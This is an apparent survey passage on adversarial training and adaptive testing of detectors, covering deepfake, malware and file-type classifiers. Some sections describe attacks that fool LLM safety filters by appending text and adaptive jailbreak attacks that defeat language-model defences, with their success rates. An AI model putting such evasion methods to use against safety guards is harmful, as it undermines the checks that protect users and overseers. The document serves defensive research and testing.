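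In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, a benchmark published in January 2026, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas measured how far resistance to one attack carries over to others. They trained five detectors of manipulated faces on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of real and fake videos. The three attacks they used all follow a detector's gradients, and none is a trained generator. FGSM takes one step, PGD takes several, and FPBA targets the image's frequency spectrum as well as its pixels. No attack could change a colour value by more than 9 on a scale of 0 to 255. For adversarial training, they trained each detector from scratch on 80% ordinary images and 20% adversarially altered ones.

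The table gives the share of altered images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over the five designs:

| Attacks in training | PGD succeeds | FGSM succeeds | FPBA succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Results varied widely between detector designs, which the averages don't show. After PGD training, PGD succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against any of the five detectors, but FGSM's success rate still ranged from 7% to 43%. After FGSM training, PGD's success rate ranged from 8% to 72%.

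Training on any one of the attacks gave some protection against the other two. The remaining failures probably occurred because the training data covered too few kinds of attack, and the detectors learned to recognise only the traces of those they had seen. A conflict like the one in the 17-feature example is less likely, because the detectors trained on all three attacks resisted all three at once.

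Training on a mix of attacks helped less against an attack left out of the mix than against those included. PGD succeeded 29.7% of the time after training on both FGSM and FPBA, compared with about half the time after training on either alone. But FPBA succeeded 35.7% of the time after training on PGD and FGSM, slightly more than the 29.5% after training on PGD alone. So adding an attack to the mix doesn't guarantee better protection against a new one. The total share of altered images stayed at 20%, so each added attack left fewer examples of the others.

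After a detector was trained on all three attacks, attacks made with a different detector design still succeeded 20.1% of the time. Training on images made with all five designs cut this to 6.2%, but it raised the success rate of attacks made with the detector's own design from 1.1% to 5.2%. This increase may have occurred because the researchers had to spread the same share of altered images over 15 combinations of attack and design.

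On images from Celeb-DF-V2, a separate face collection, adversarial training sometimes made the detectors easier to fool. Attacks made with the same detector design succeeded 53.0% of the time without adversarial training, 59.1% after training on all three attacks and 66.1% after training on FGSM alone. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors had overfitted to the traces of the training attacks.

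This did not show up in the detectors' performance on clean images. On FaceForensics++, the AUC was 95.4% without adversarial training and between 94.3% and 95.5% with it. On Celeb-DF-V2, it rose from 79.8% to between 81.7% and 82.9%. Serrano and colleagues also created every attack image against the original detectors, so the low success rates in the table don't apply to an attacker who targets the retrained ones.

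### Training a filter for language models

The labels used in adversarial training can determine which other attacks a detector misses. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) studied attacks that add text to a harmful request so that a safety filter judges the added text instead. Most experiments used Shieldstral, a filter with about 3 billion parameters. The attacks come from a hand-written grammar, not a trained generator, and Kanwat kept whole branches of the grammar out of training.

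Naive adversarial training, in this study, means fitting the filter to attacked and ordinary texts with labels of 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful. Kanwat's own method replaces these labels with scores from a frozen copy of the original filter. If f₀ is that filter's score, c is the whole text and s is one of its parts, the target is

$$\text{target}(c)=\max\Big(f_0(c),\ \max_{s} f_0(s)\Big)$$

so the retrained filter should rate a text at least as harmful as its most harmful part. Ranges in the table cover two training runs:

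| | Original filter | Kanwat's method | Naive adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from held-out families that succeed | 85.1% | 1.2–2.0% | 0.9–1.1% |
| Ordinary harmful texts flagged | 47.1% | 46.4–46.7% | 83.3–84.6% |
| Ordinary harmless texts flagged | 5.9% | 5.2–5.3% | 12.6–14.9% |
| Harmless request with harmful added text, flagged | 100% | 100% | 8.0–8.6% |

Both methods worked well on held-out families. With Kanwat's method, attack success on the training families fell from 87.9% to between 1.0% and 1.8%, about the same as on held-out families. In a harder test, with new wording as well as new structures, attack success fell from 75.0% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. But in every attack in these tests, the added text came after the request, so the held-out families were similar to the training families in that respect.

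The last row shows a serious drawback of naive training. The naively trained filter seems to have learned to resist the training attacks by ignoring the added text. It missed more than nine in ten texts whose harmful content was in the added part, all of which the original filter had caught. A test on the held-out families alone would have favoured naive training.

Naive training also more than doubled false alarms on ordinary text, although the detector caught far more harmful text. The detector's AUC rose from 0.81 to over 0.92, so it was separating harmful from ordinary text better, not just flagging more of both. Part of this improvement probably came from learning the correct labels for the kinds of text in the test, which has little to do with attacks. Kanwat kept no scores for individual ordinary texts and so could not compare the two methods at the same detection rate.

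The side effects of Kanwat's method varied between filters. On Shieldstral, AUC fell by less than 0.01, although the test was too small to show that the loss stayed within the limit set in advance. On Llama Guard 3, the method cut the attack success rate on held-out families from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the filter then flagged 22.5% of harmless texts with the same kind of added structure, up from 2.4%. On Qwen3Guard, such false alarms rose from 10.5% to 25.9%. Few ordinary texts have this structure, so a standard false positive test could easily miss the problem.

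### Attacks that a detector used to catch

A detector can improve on average and still miss attacks that its previous version caught. Researchers call such a change from a right answer to a wrong one a "negative flip", and the opposite a "positive flip". For detection rates,

$$\text{new rate}-\text{old rate}=\text{positive flips}-\text{negative flips}$$

with both kinds of flip as shares of all attacks. Suppose that the old version catches 900 of 1,000 malware programs. The update catches 60 of the 100 that the old version missed but loses 40 of the 900. The detection rate rises from 90% to 92%, yet 40 known programs can now get through. Their authors need only send them again.

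*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) measured negative flips in detectors updated with every three months of new apps. On one dataset of 75,000 apps, a small neural network updated only on the new apps stopped detecting an average of 3.2% of malware at each update. For linear detectors, the figure was up to 6.4%. Updating the neural network on all the data collected so far reduced its figure to 1.2%, but this takes more and more computation as the data accumulate.

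To reduce the flips without keeping all the old data, Ghiani and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for each training example:

$$\lambda\,\big[\,1+0.5\times\mathbb{1}(\text{old version correct})\,\big]\times\tfrac12\,\lVert f_{\text{new}}(x)-f_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$$

Training penalizes the new version for any change in its output f from the old version's, and the penalty is 1.5 times as large where the old version was right. This cut the neural network's negative flips on malware from 3.2% to 1.1%, while its detection rate fell only from 84.0% to 83.7%. On a second dataset, flips fell from 2.9% to 1.8%, but detection fell from 84.9% to 81.3%. The penalty also discourages useful changes, so a developer could end up with a more consistent detector that catches fewer attacks.

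These updates added new apps, not attacks made to fool the detector, so the figures don't measure regression caused by adversarial training. *Updating Windows Malware Detectors* (2024) studies such regression and warns that a more robust detector may misclassify threats that its predecessor caught. Robustness can also regress, even when an update is meant to improve it. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of negative flips to inputs on which the model withstood an attack before an update but not after it.

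A developer can keep the old detector's catches by running it alongside the new one, leaving its threshold unchanged, and flagging anything that either detector flags. This can raise the false positive rate. If each detector has a rate of 0.1%, the combined rate is between 0.1% and 0.2%, depending on how often they flag the same legitimate inputs. If that is too high, the developer can replace the old detector but should first run the new one on an archive of past attacks and examine every one it misses.

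### Computation

For a neural network, one step of a gradient attack takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training. Training on fresh attacks with K steps each therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as long as ordinary training, or about 2 times for FGSM and 11 times for ten-step PGD. Serrano and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation by creating their attack images once, before retraining, but images made this way aren't updated as the detector changes.

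More computation doesn't always produce a better detector. In *RoMA*'s tests, the best of five adversarial training methods was also the fastest, and the second best took more than twice as long.

Attacks on real programs are harder to fit into training than attacks on feature vectors. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares the two. The researchers computed gradient attacks on feature vectors afresh for each small batch of training data. The MalGuise attack alters real malware, so they had to run it beforehand against the undefended detector. Whether a program evades detection also depends on the threshold, so they ran MalGuise with thresholds set for three false positive rates and combined the programs that did.

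Repeating such an attack for every new version of the detector can take days. AIMED takes about 19 hours to alter 1,500 malware programs. At that speed, 15 training rounds of the same size would take nearly 12 days on one machine.

Training a detector on fewer ordinary files to save computation can also weaken it against evasion. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three stages. The first checks for known byte patterns in hundredths of a second, the second examines the file with a learned detector in a fraction of a second, and the third runs the file in isolation, often for several seconds. Training the later stages only on files the earlier stages had left undecided saved time and reduced detection performance only slightly, but it made the system easier to evade.

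Retraining doesn't slow down a detector whose design stays the same, but in a layered system it can add work for later stages. If a retrained second stage gives less decisive scores, it sends more files to the third. For a service that scans a million files a day, sending an additional 1% of them to the third stage would add about 14 hours of processing a day at five seconds per file.

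## Attacking the retrained detector again

Catching every attack in its new training data shows only that a retrained detector can learn those attacks. The attacker made them to fool the previous version, and attacks made to fool the new one may look different. Fresh samples from the same generator share the traces the detector has just learned to recognize, so an adaptive test lets the attacker develop new attacks against the retrained detector.

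### Ten rounds of MalGAN

Hu and Tan ran such a test in 2017, as a second experiment with MalGAN. They retrained the random forest on MalGAN's altered malware, then trained the generator again, this time against the new forest. These are the detection rates on test malware:

| Random forest | Attacks from the first generator | Attacks from the retrained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.19% | – |
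| Retrained | 100% | 0% |

Retraining the generator for one epoch reduced detection from 100% to 0%. Hu and Tan alternated between retraining the detector and retraining the generator ten times and got the same result each time. Each retrained forest would have passed an ordinary test on held-out samples.

They concluded that machine learning can hardly work against such an attacker, partly because the attacker can adapt faster than the defender. An antivirus company has to collect and label many altered programs before it can retrain its detector, while malware authors can get a copy of the new detector as soon as the company releases it.

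The experiment favoured the attacker, though, because the generator again altered feature vectors rather than working programs. With shared training data, one epoch also required the detector to label about 108,000 programs. Hu and Tan don't say whether the forest kept the attacks from earlier rounds in its training data.

### Does the attacker always win?

*Mal-D2GAN* repeated the experiment in 2025 with 20,000 programs and three generators. One was MalGAN. Mal-LSGAN is a variant with a different loss, and Mal-D2GAN adds a second network that learns to tell generated malware from harmless programs, so its generator has to fool both networks. After retraining, every detector caught 100% of the old attacks. The generators then trained for another five epochs against the new detectors, which afterwards caught these shares:

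| Retrained detector | Mal-D2GAN | MalGAN | Mal-LSGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.29% | 16.96% | 100% |
| Decision tree | 0.88% | 36.90% | 20.07% |
| AdaBoost | 0.00% | 20.72% | 14.37% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.00% | 43.61% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours | 14.66% | 87.29% | 11.14% |

So the attacker doesn't win with every generator. But the two results of 100% are weak evidence that the detectors are strong, because a generator that had failed to train would produce the same figure. Testing Mal-D2GAN's attacks on those two detectors would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

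MalGAN was also much weaker here than in the original study. Before retraining, the random forest caught 31.80% of its attacks, compared with 0.19% in Hu and Tan's experiment. The detection rate before retraining is a better baseline for judging the defence than the 100% on old attacks, because the generator had trained against the detector it faced both times, before and after retraining. By that measure, retraining made the random forest worse, lowering its detection rate from 31.80% to 16.96%. It raised the decision tree's rate from 6.33% to 36.90% and nearest neighbours' from 61.31% to 87.29%.

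More rounds can turn the result in the defender's favour. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, used MAB-malware, a program that learns by trial and error which changes to a Windows file get past a detector. They retrained a random forest after each round on the attacks from all rounds so far. In the table, the attacker always works against the latest detector:

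| Malware family | Evasion before retraining | After one retraining | After three to five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

For DCRat, the attacker produced a full batch of 155 evasive files in each of three successive rounds, and then its success fell sharply. A developer who stopped after one retraining would have concluded that retraining was useless.

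The tests were small, with about 50 malware files per family. The remaining 1.89% for Strab is one file in 53. Jurečková and colleagues report that the average number of queries per evasion for this family rose from 31 to 3,118, but the second figure comes from that one file. Since MAB-malware supplied both the training attacks and the final test, the results don't show how the detectors would perform against another tool.

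Two differences from MalGAN might explain why the defender did so much better. The random forest's training set kept every earlier attack, and MAB-malware could only make changes that left the file working, so it had fewer options to try.

How much retraining helps also depends on the detector's design. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, simulated 30 months in which an attacker with full knowledge altered every malicious Android app. Each month, the detector trained on labels for the 400 apps it was least sure about, which could include altered ones. When the altered apps were kept out of the training data, the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time against 12 of the 13 tested detectors that had no built-in guarantee against such attacks. When they were included, its success rate fell to between 20% and 36% against four of the 13 but stayed at about 80% or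 higher against eight others. Drebin, a linear detector, still missed every altered app.

### A protocol for adaptive tests

A test that would expose the problems above has six steps:

1. Write down what the attacker knows about the detector, which changes they can make and how many queries they get, both per input and in total.
2. Freeze the retrained detector and set its threshold as for the train-test matrix, with the same target false positive rate for every version.
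3. Retrain the generator against this detector until its success on validation attacks stops improving. Run the same procedure against the original detector as a control. If the generator fails there too, the attack is broken and its failure against the new detector means little.
4. Run other kinds of attack, including a search on each input separately and random changes with the same number of attempts. Count an attack as missed if any of the methods gets it past the detector.
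5. Check that the successful attacks still work.
6. Add the successful attacks to the training data without removing the old ones, retrain the detector, and go back to step 2. For each round, record detection of the newest attacks, the queries per evasion and clean performance.

Results from attackers with different knowledge are not comparable. Herzog and colleagues gave five attackers the same basic ability, adding up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each app, and averaged their success over the detectors without a guarantee:

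| Attacker | What the attacker uses | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Blind random | The detector's label after each addition | 62.3% |
| Informed random | The label and the list of features | 82.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | The score and the list of features | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | The score and the list of features | 89.5% |
| APG | Everything, including the model itself | 96.4% |

Even an attacker who picked code blindly succeeded most of the time. AdvDroidZero had access to the detector's scores but did worse than random choices from an informed list, so more access doesn't guarantee a better attack. A developer who had tested the detectors only against AdvDroidZero would have thought they were much safer than they were.

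McFadden and colleagues recommend giving the attacker full access when measuring what adversarial training achieved. With restricted access, an attack can fail because the detector is robust or because the attacker couldn't find a strategy that would have worked. A second test with realistic access then estimates the risk in actual use.

The tests should also cover conditions that the detector was not trained on. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* includes tests with attacks of a different type from those in training, and with attackers who make larger changes than the developer expected.

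The number of test attacks limits what a perfect score can show. If the true evasion rate is p, the chance that none of n independent attacks gets through is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest evasion rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 50 attacks, as in the tests on DCRat, the true rate could be about 6%. A developer needs about 300 attacks to rule out a rate above 1%.

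### Training on attacks aimed at the detector

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) used adaptive attacks in both training and testing. Their method, RADAR, trains detectors that check images for adversarial changes before a classifier labels them. The attacker has full access to both models and must fool both with one small change to the image.

Fooling both the classifier and the detector is harder than fooling one model, because a step that helps against the classifier can make the image look more suspicious to the detector. Lapid and colleagues used two attacks that deal with this conflict. Selective PGD works only on whichever model it hasn't fooled yet. Orthogonal PGD removes the part of each step that would interfere with fooling the other model.

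Before RADAR, all the detectors caught ordinary PGD attacks perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. Against the two adaptive attacks, the AUC was close to zero in most cases, meaning the detector rated nearly every attack as less suspicious than nearly every legitimate image. RADAR then trained each detector for 20 passes on equal numbers of ordinary images and orthogonal PGD attacks, recomputing the attacks for every batch.

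Lapid and colleagues tested six detector designs on three image datasets. With false positives fixed at 5%, retraining the detectors cut the average success of adaptive attacks from 84–99% to 0–2%, depending on the dataset and attack. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same, but only because they left the classifier unchanged and ignored the detector's false alarms when measuring accuracy.

RADAR shows that a detector can withstand an attacker who knows everything about it, at least for the kind of attack it trained on. The two adaptive attacks are similar, and both follow gradients. After training, the attacks stalled early, at losses far higher than before. This could mean that few evasive images remained, or only that the gradients no longer led to them. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help distinguish these explanations. Attacks that made smaller changes than those used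 in training also succeeded more often, reaching a 17% success rate in some tests. Developers should therefore test smaller changes as well as larger ones.

### Keeping part of the detector secret

In the Gmail study, Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika, the model that sends each attachment to the right malware scanner. Magika was public, and Gmail used the same version, so an attacker could compute gradients on their own computer without querying Gmail. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool the model 90% of the time while leaving the file valid. With Google's permission, the researchers got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, although they also had to remove its file extension.

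They then looked for a private version of the model that attacks on the public one wouldn't fool. In these tests, the attacker knows the method but not the private model's parameters, and trains substitutes to imitate it:

- A model retrained from a different random starting point cut the attack's success from 90% to 35% with ten changed bytes. Training more substitutes restored most of the attacker's advantage.
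- A model that read its bytes from secret positions in the file held out for longer. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes still succeeded more than 90% of the time, and sending probe files to discover the positions reduced the work.

Google's deployed defence puts the input through one round of AES, a standard encryption method, with a secret key. Changing one byte of the file then changes the scrambled input in a way that an attacker without the key can't predict. More rounds would hide more but also destroy the patterns the model relies on. An attacker with 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key, had to change 50 bytes to succeed only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

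The first attacker had the exact model and succeeded 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes. The second had neither the model nor its key, and succeeded 20% of the time by changing 50. The improvement therefore comes from secrecy, and an attacker who steals the key or sends enough queries to the deployed model could still succeed. The number of bytes is also only a rough measure of effort, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, since most common file formats have room for more than 1,000 changed bytes in the part of the file they examined. They aimed to stop the model being the weakest part of Gmail's defences, not to make it impossible to fool.

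### More attempts or better information?

Defences for language models often do well in fixed tests and badly in adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 such defences by adapting their attacks. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero. An adaptive attacker gets more attempts than a fixed test allows and can learn from each reply.

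*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a defence that added safety instructions to every request and had the model check its own answer before releasing it. The attacker was another language model, which had ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. In one version of the test, the attacker read the replies, and in another it learned only that each attempt had failed.

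| Defence | Fixed test | Ten attempts, replies hidden | Ten attempts, replies visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 70 | 72 |
| Layered | 11 | 41 | 48 |

Most of the gap came from extra attempts, which account for 37 of the 39 additional successes without a defence and 30 of the 37 with the layered defence. In both cases, the effect of reading the replies was small enough to be chance, though a test with 100 requests could easily miss a real effect of a few percentage points.

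Extra attempts don't help equally with every request. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed 69% of the time, not the observed 41%. Some requests must therefore be much harder than others, and the attacker needs a better approach for those.

The comparison covers one fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and an attacker that rewrites its prompts but doesn't train. A generator such as MalGAN's depends much more on feedback, because its substitute detector learns from the target detector's labels. A developer can test whether feedback or the number of attempts matters more for a particular detector by giving the same number of attempts to a random attacker or one that sees no replies.

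### Slowing the attacker down

Query limits work best against attackers who train on the detector's outputs. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one epoch of MalGAN would take 108 days, and an antivirus company that updated its detector every month would change it three times in that period. But this limit wouldn't stop MAB-malware, which needed 16 to 31 queries per evasion against the original detectors. After one retraining, it needed 932 queries on average for Mokes but only 60 for DCRat.

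Query limits also do nothing against attackers who train without querying the deployed detector. The attackers that Debicha and colleagues studied never queried it, and the public copy of Magika had no query limit. An attacker with many accounts can get around a per-account limit by splitting the queries among them.

Delaying the detector's answers slows attacks in which each step depends on the previous answer. With a one-hour delay, a sequence of 932 queries would take about 39 days. But an attacker could still work on many files at once, and legitimate users would have to wait too. The results of Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that withholding information without reducing the number of attempts may achieve little.

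A feature that the attacker cannot change without breaking the attack is a more durable obstacle. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) calls these "conserved features". One example is the entry in a malicious PDF that makes a script run when somebody opens the file. Statistics on ordinary data can't identify such features. For example, malicious PDFs often lack an author's name, so its absence is a useful sign of malware, but an attacker can add a name in seconds. Finding conserved features requires knowing how the attack works, or changing one feature at a time and testing whether the attack still runs. EVAX's designers similarly claim that attacks altered enough to evade it no longer leaked data.

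*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* describes two ways to use this idea. The first is to give any classifier only features that are hard to change. The second is to choose features that an attacker can only increase, and use a detector whose score never falls when a feature increases. Herzog and colleagues built a detector of the second kind, called MalSets. It turns each feature of an app into a list of numbers, keeps the largest number in each position across the lists, and adds these up using non-negative weights.

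Suppose that an app's two malicious features have the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4), and that the weights are 2 and 1. The largest values are (0.9, 0.4), so the score is 2 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2. If the attacker adds harmless code with the values (0.1, 0.7), the largest values become (0.9, 0.7) and the score rises to 2.5. For any set of features S and any additions o,

$$f(S \cup o) \ge f(S)$$

so no amount of added code can hide malware that the detector already flags. None of the five attacks got a single detected app past MalSets, including the one with full knowledge of the model.

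Like other detectors of this kind, MalSets performs worse than a version without the guarantee when there are no attacks, with an F1 score of 38.4% compared with 48.1%. When an attacker altered every malicious app and the detectors were retrained monthly, MalSets stayed at 38.4%, while the other version fell to 36.7%, or to 30.3% if the attacker also tried to keep the altered apps from being chosen for labelling. If only a few attackers adapt, the version without the guarantee may still be the better choice.

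The guarantee also covers only additions. An attacker who can remove or disguise a malicious feature without breaking the malware can still lower the score. In tests on malicious PDFs, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that detectors of this kind resisted insertions better, but detectors trained to withstand both insertions and deletions were more robust when the attacker could make any change.
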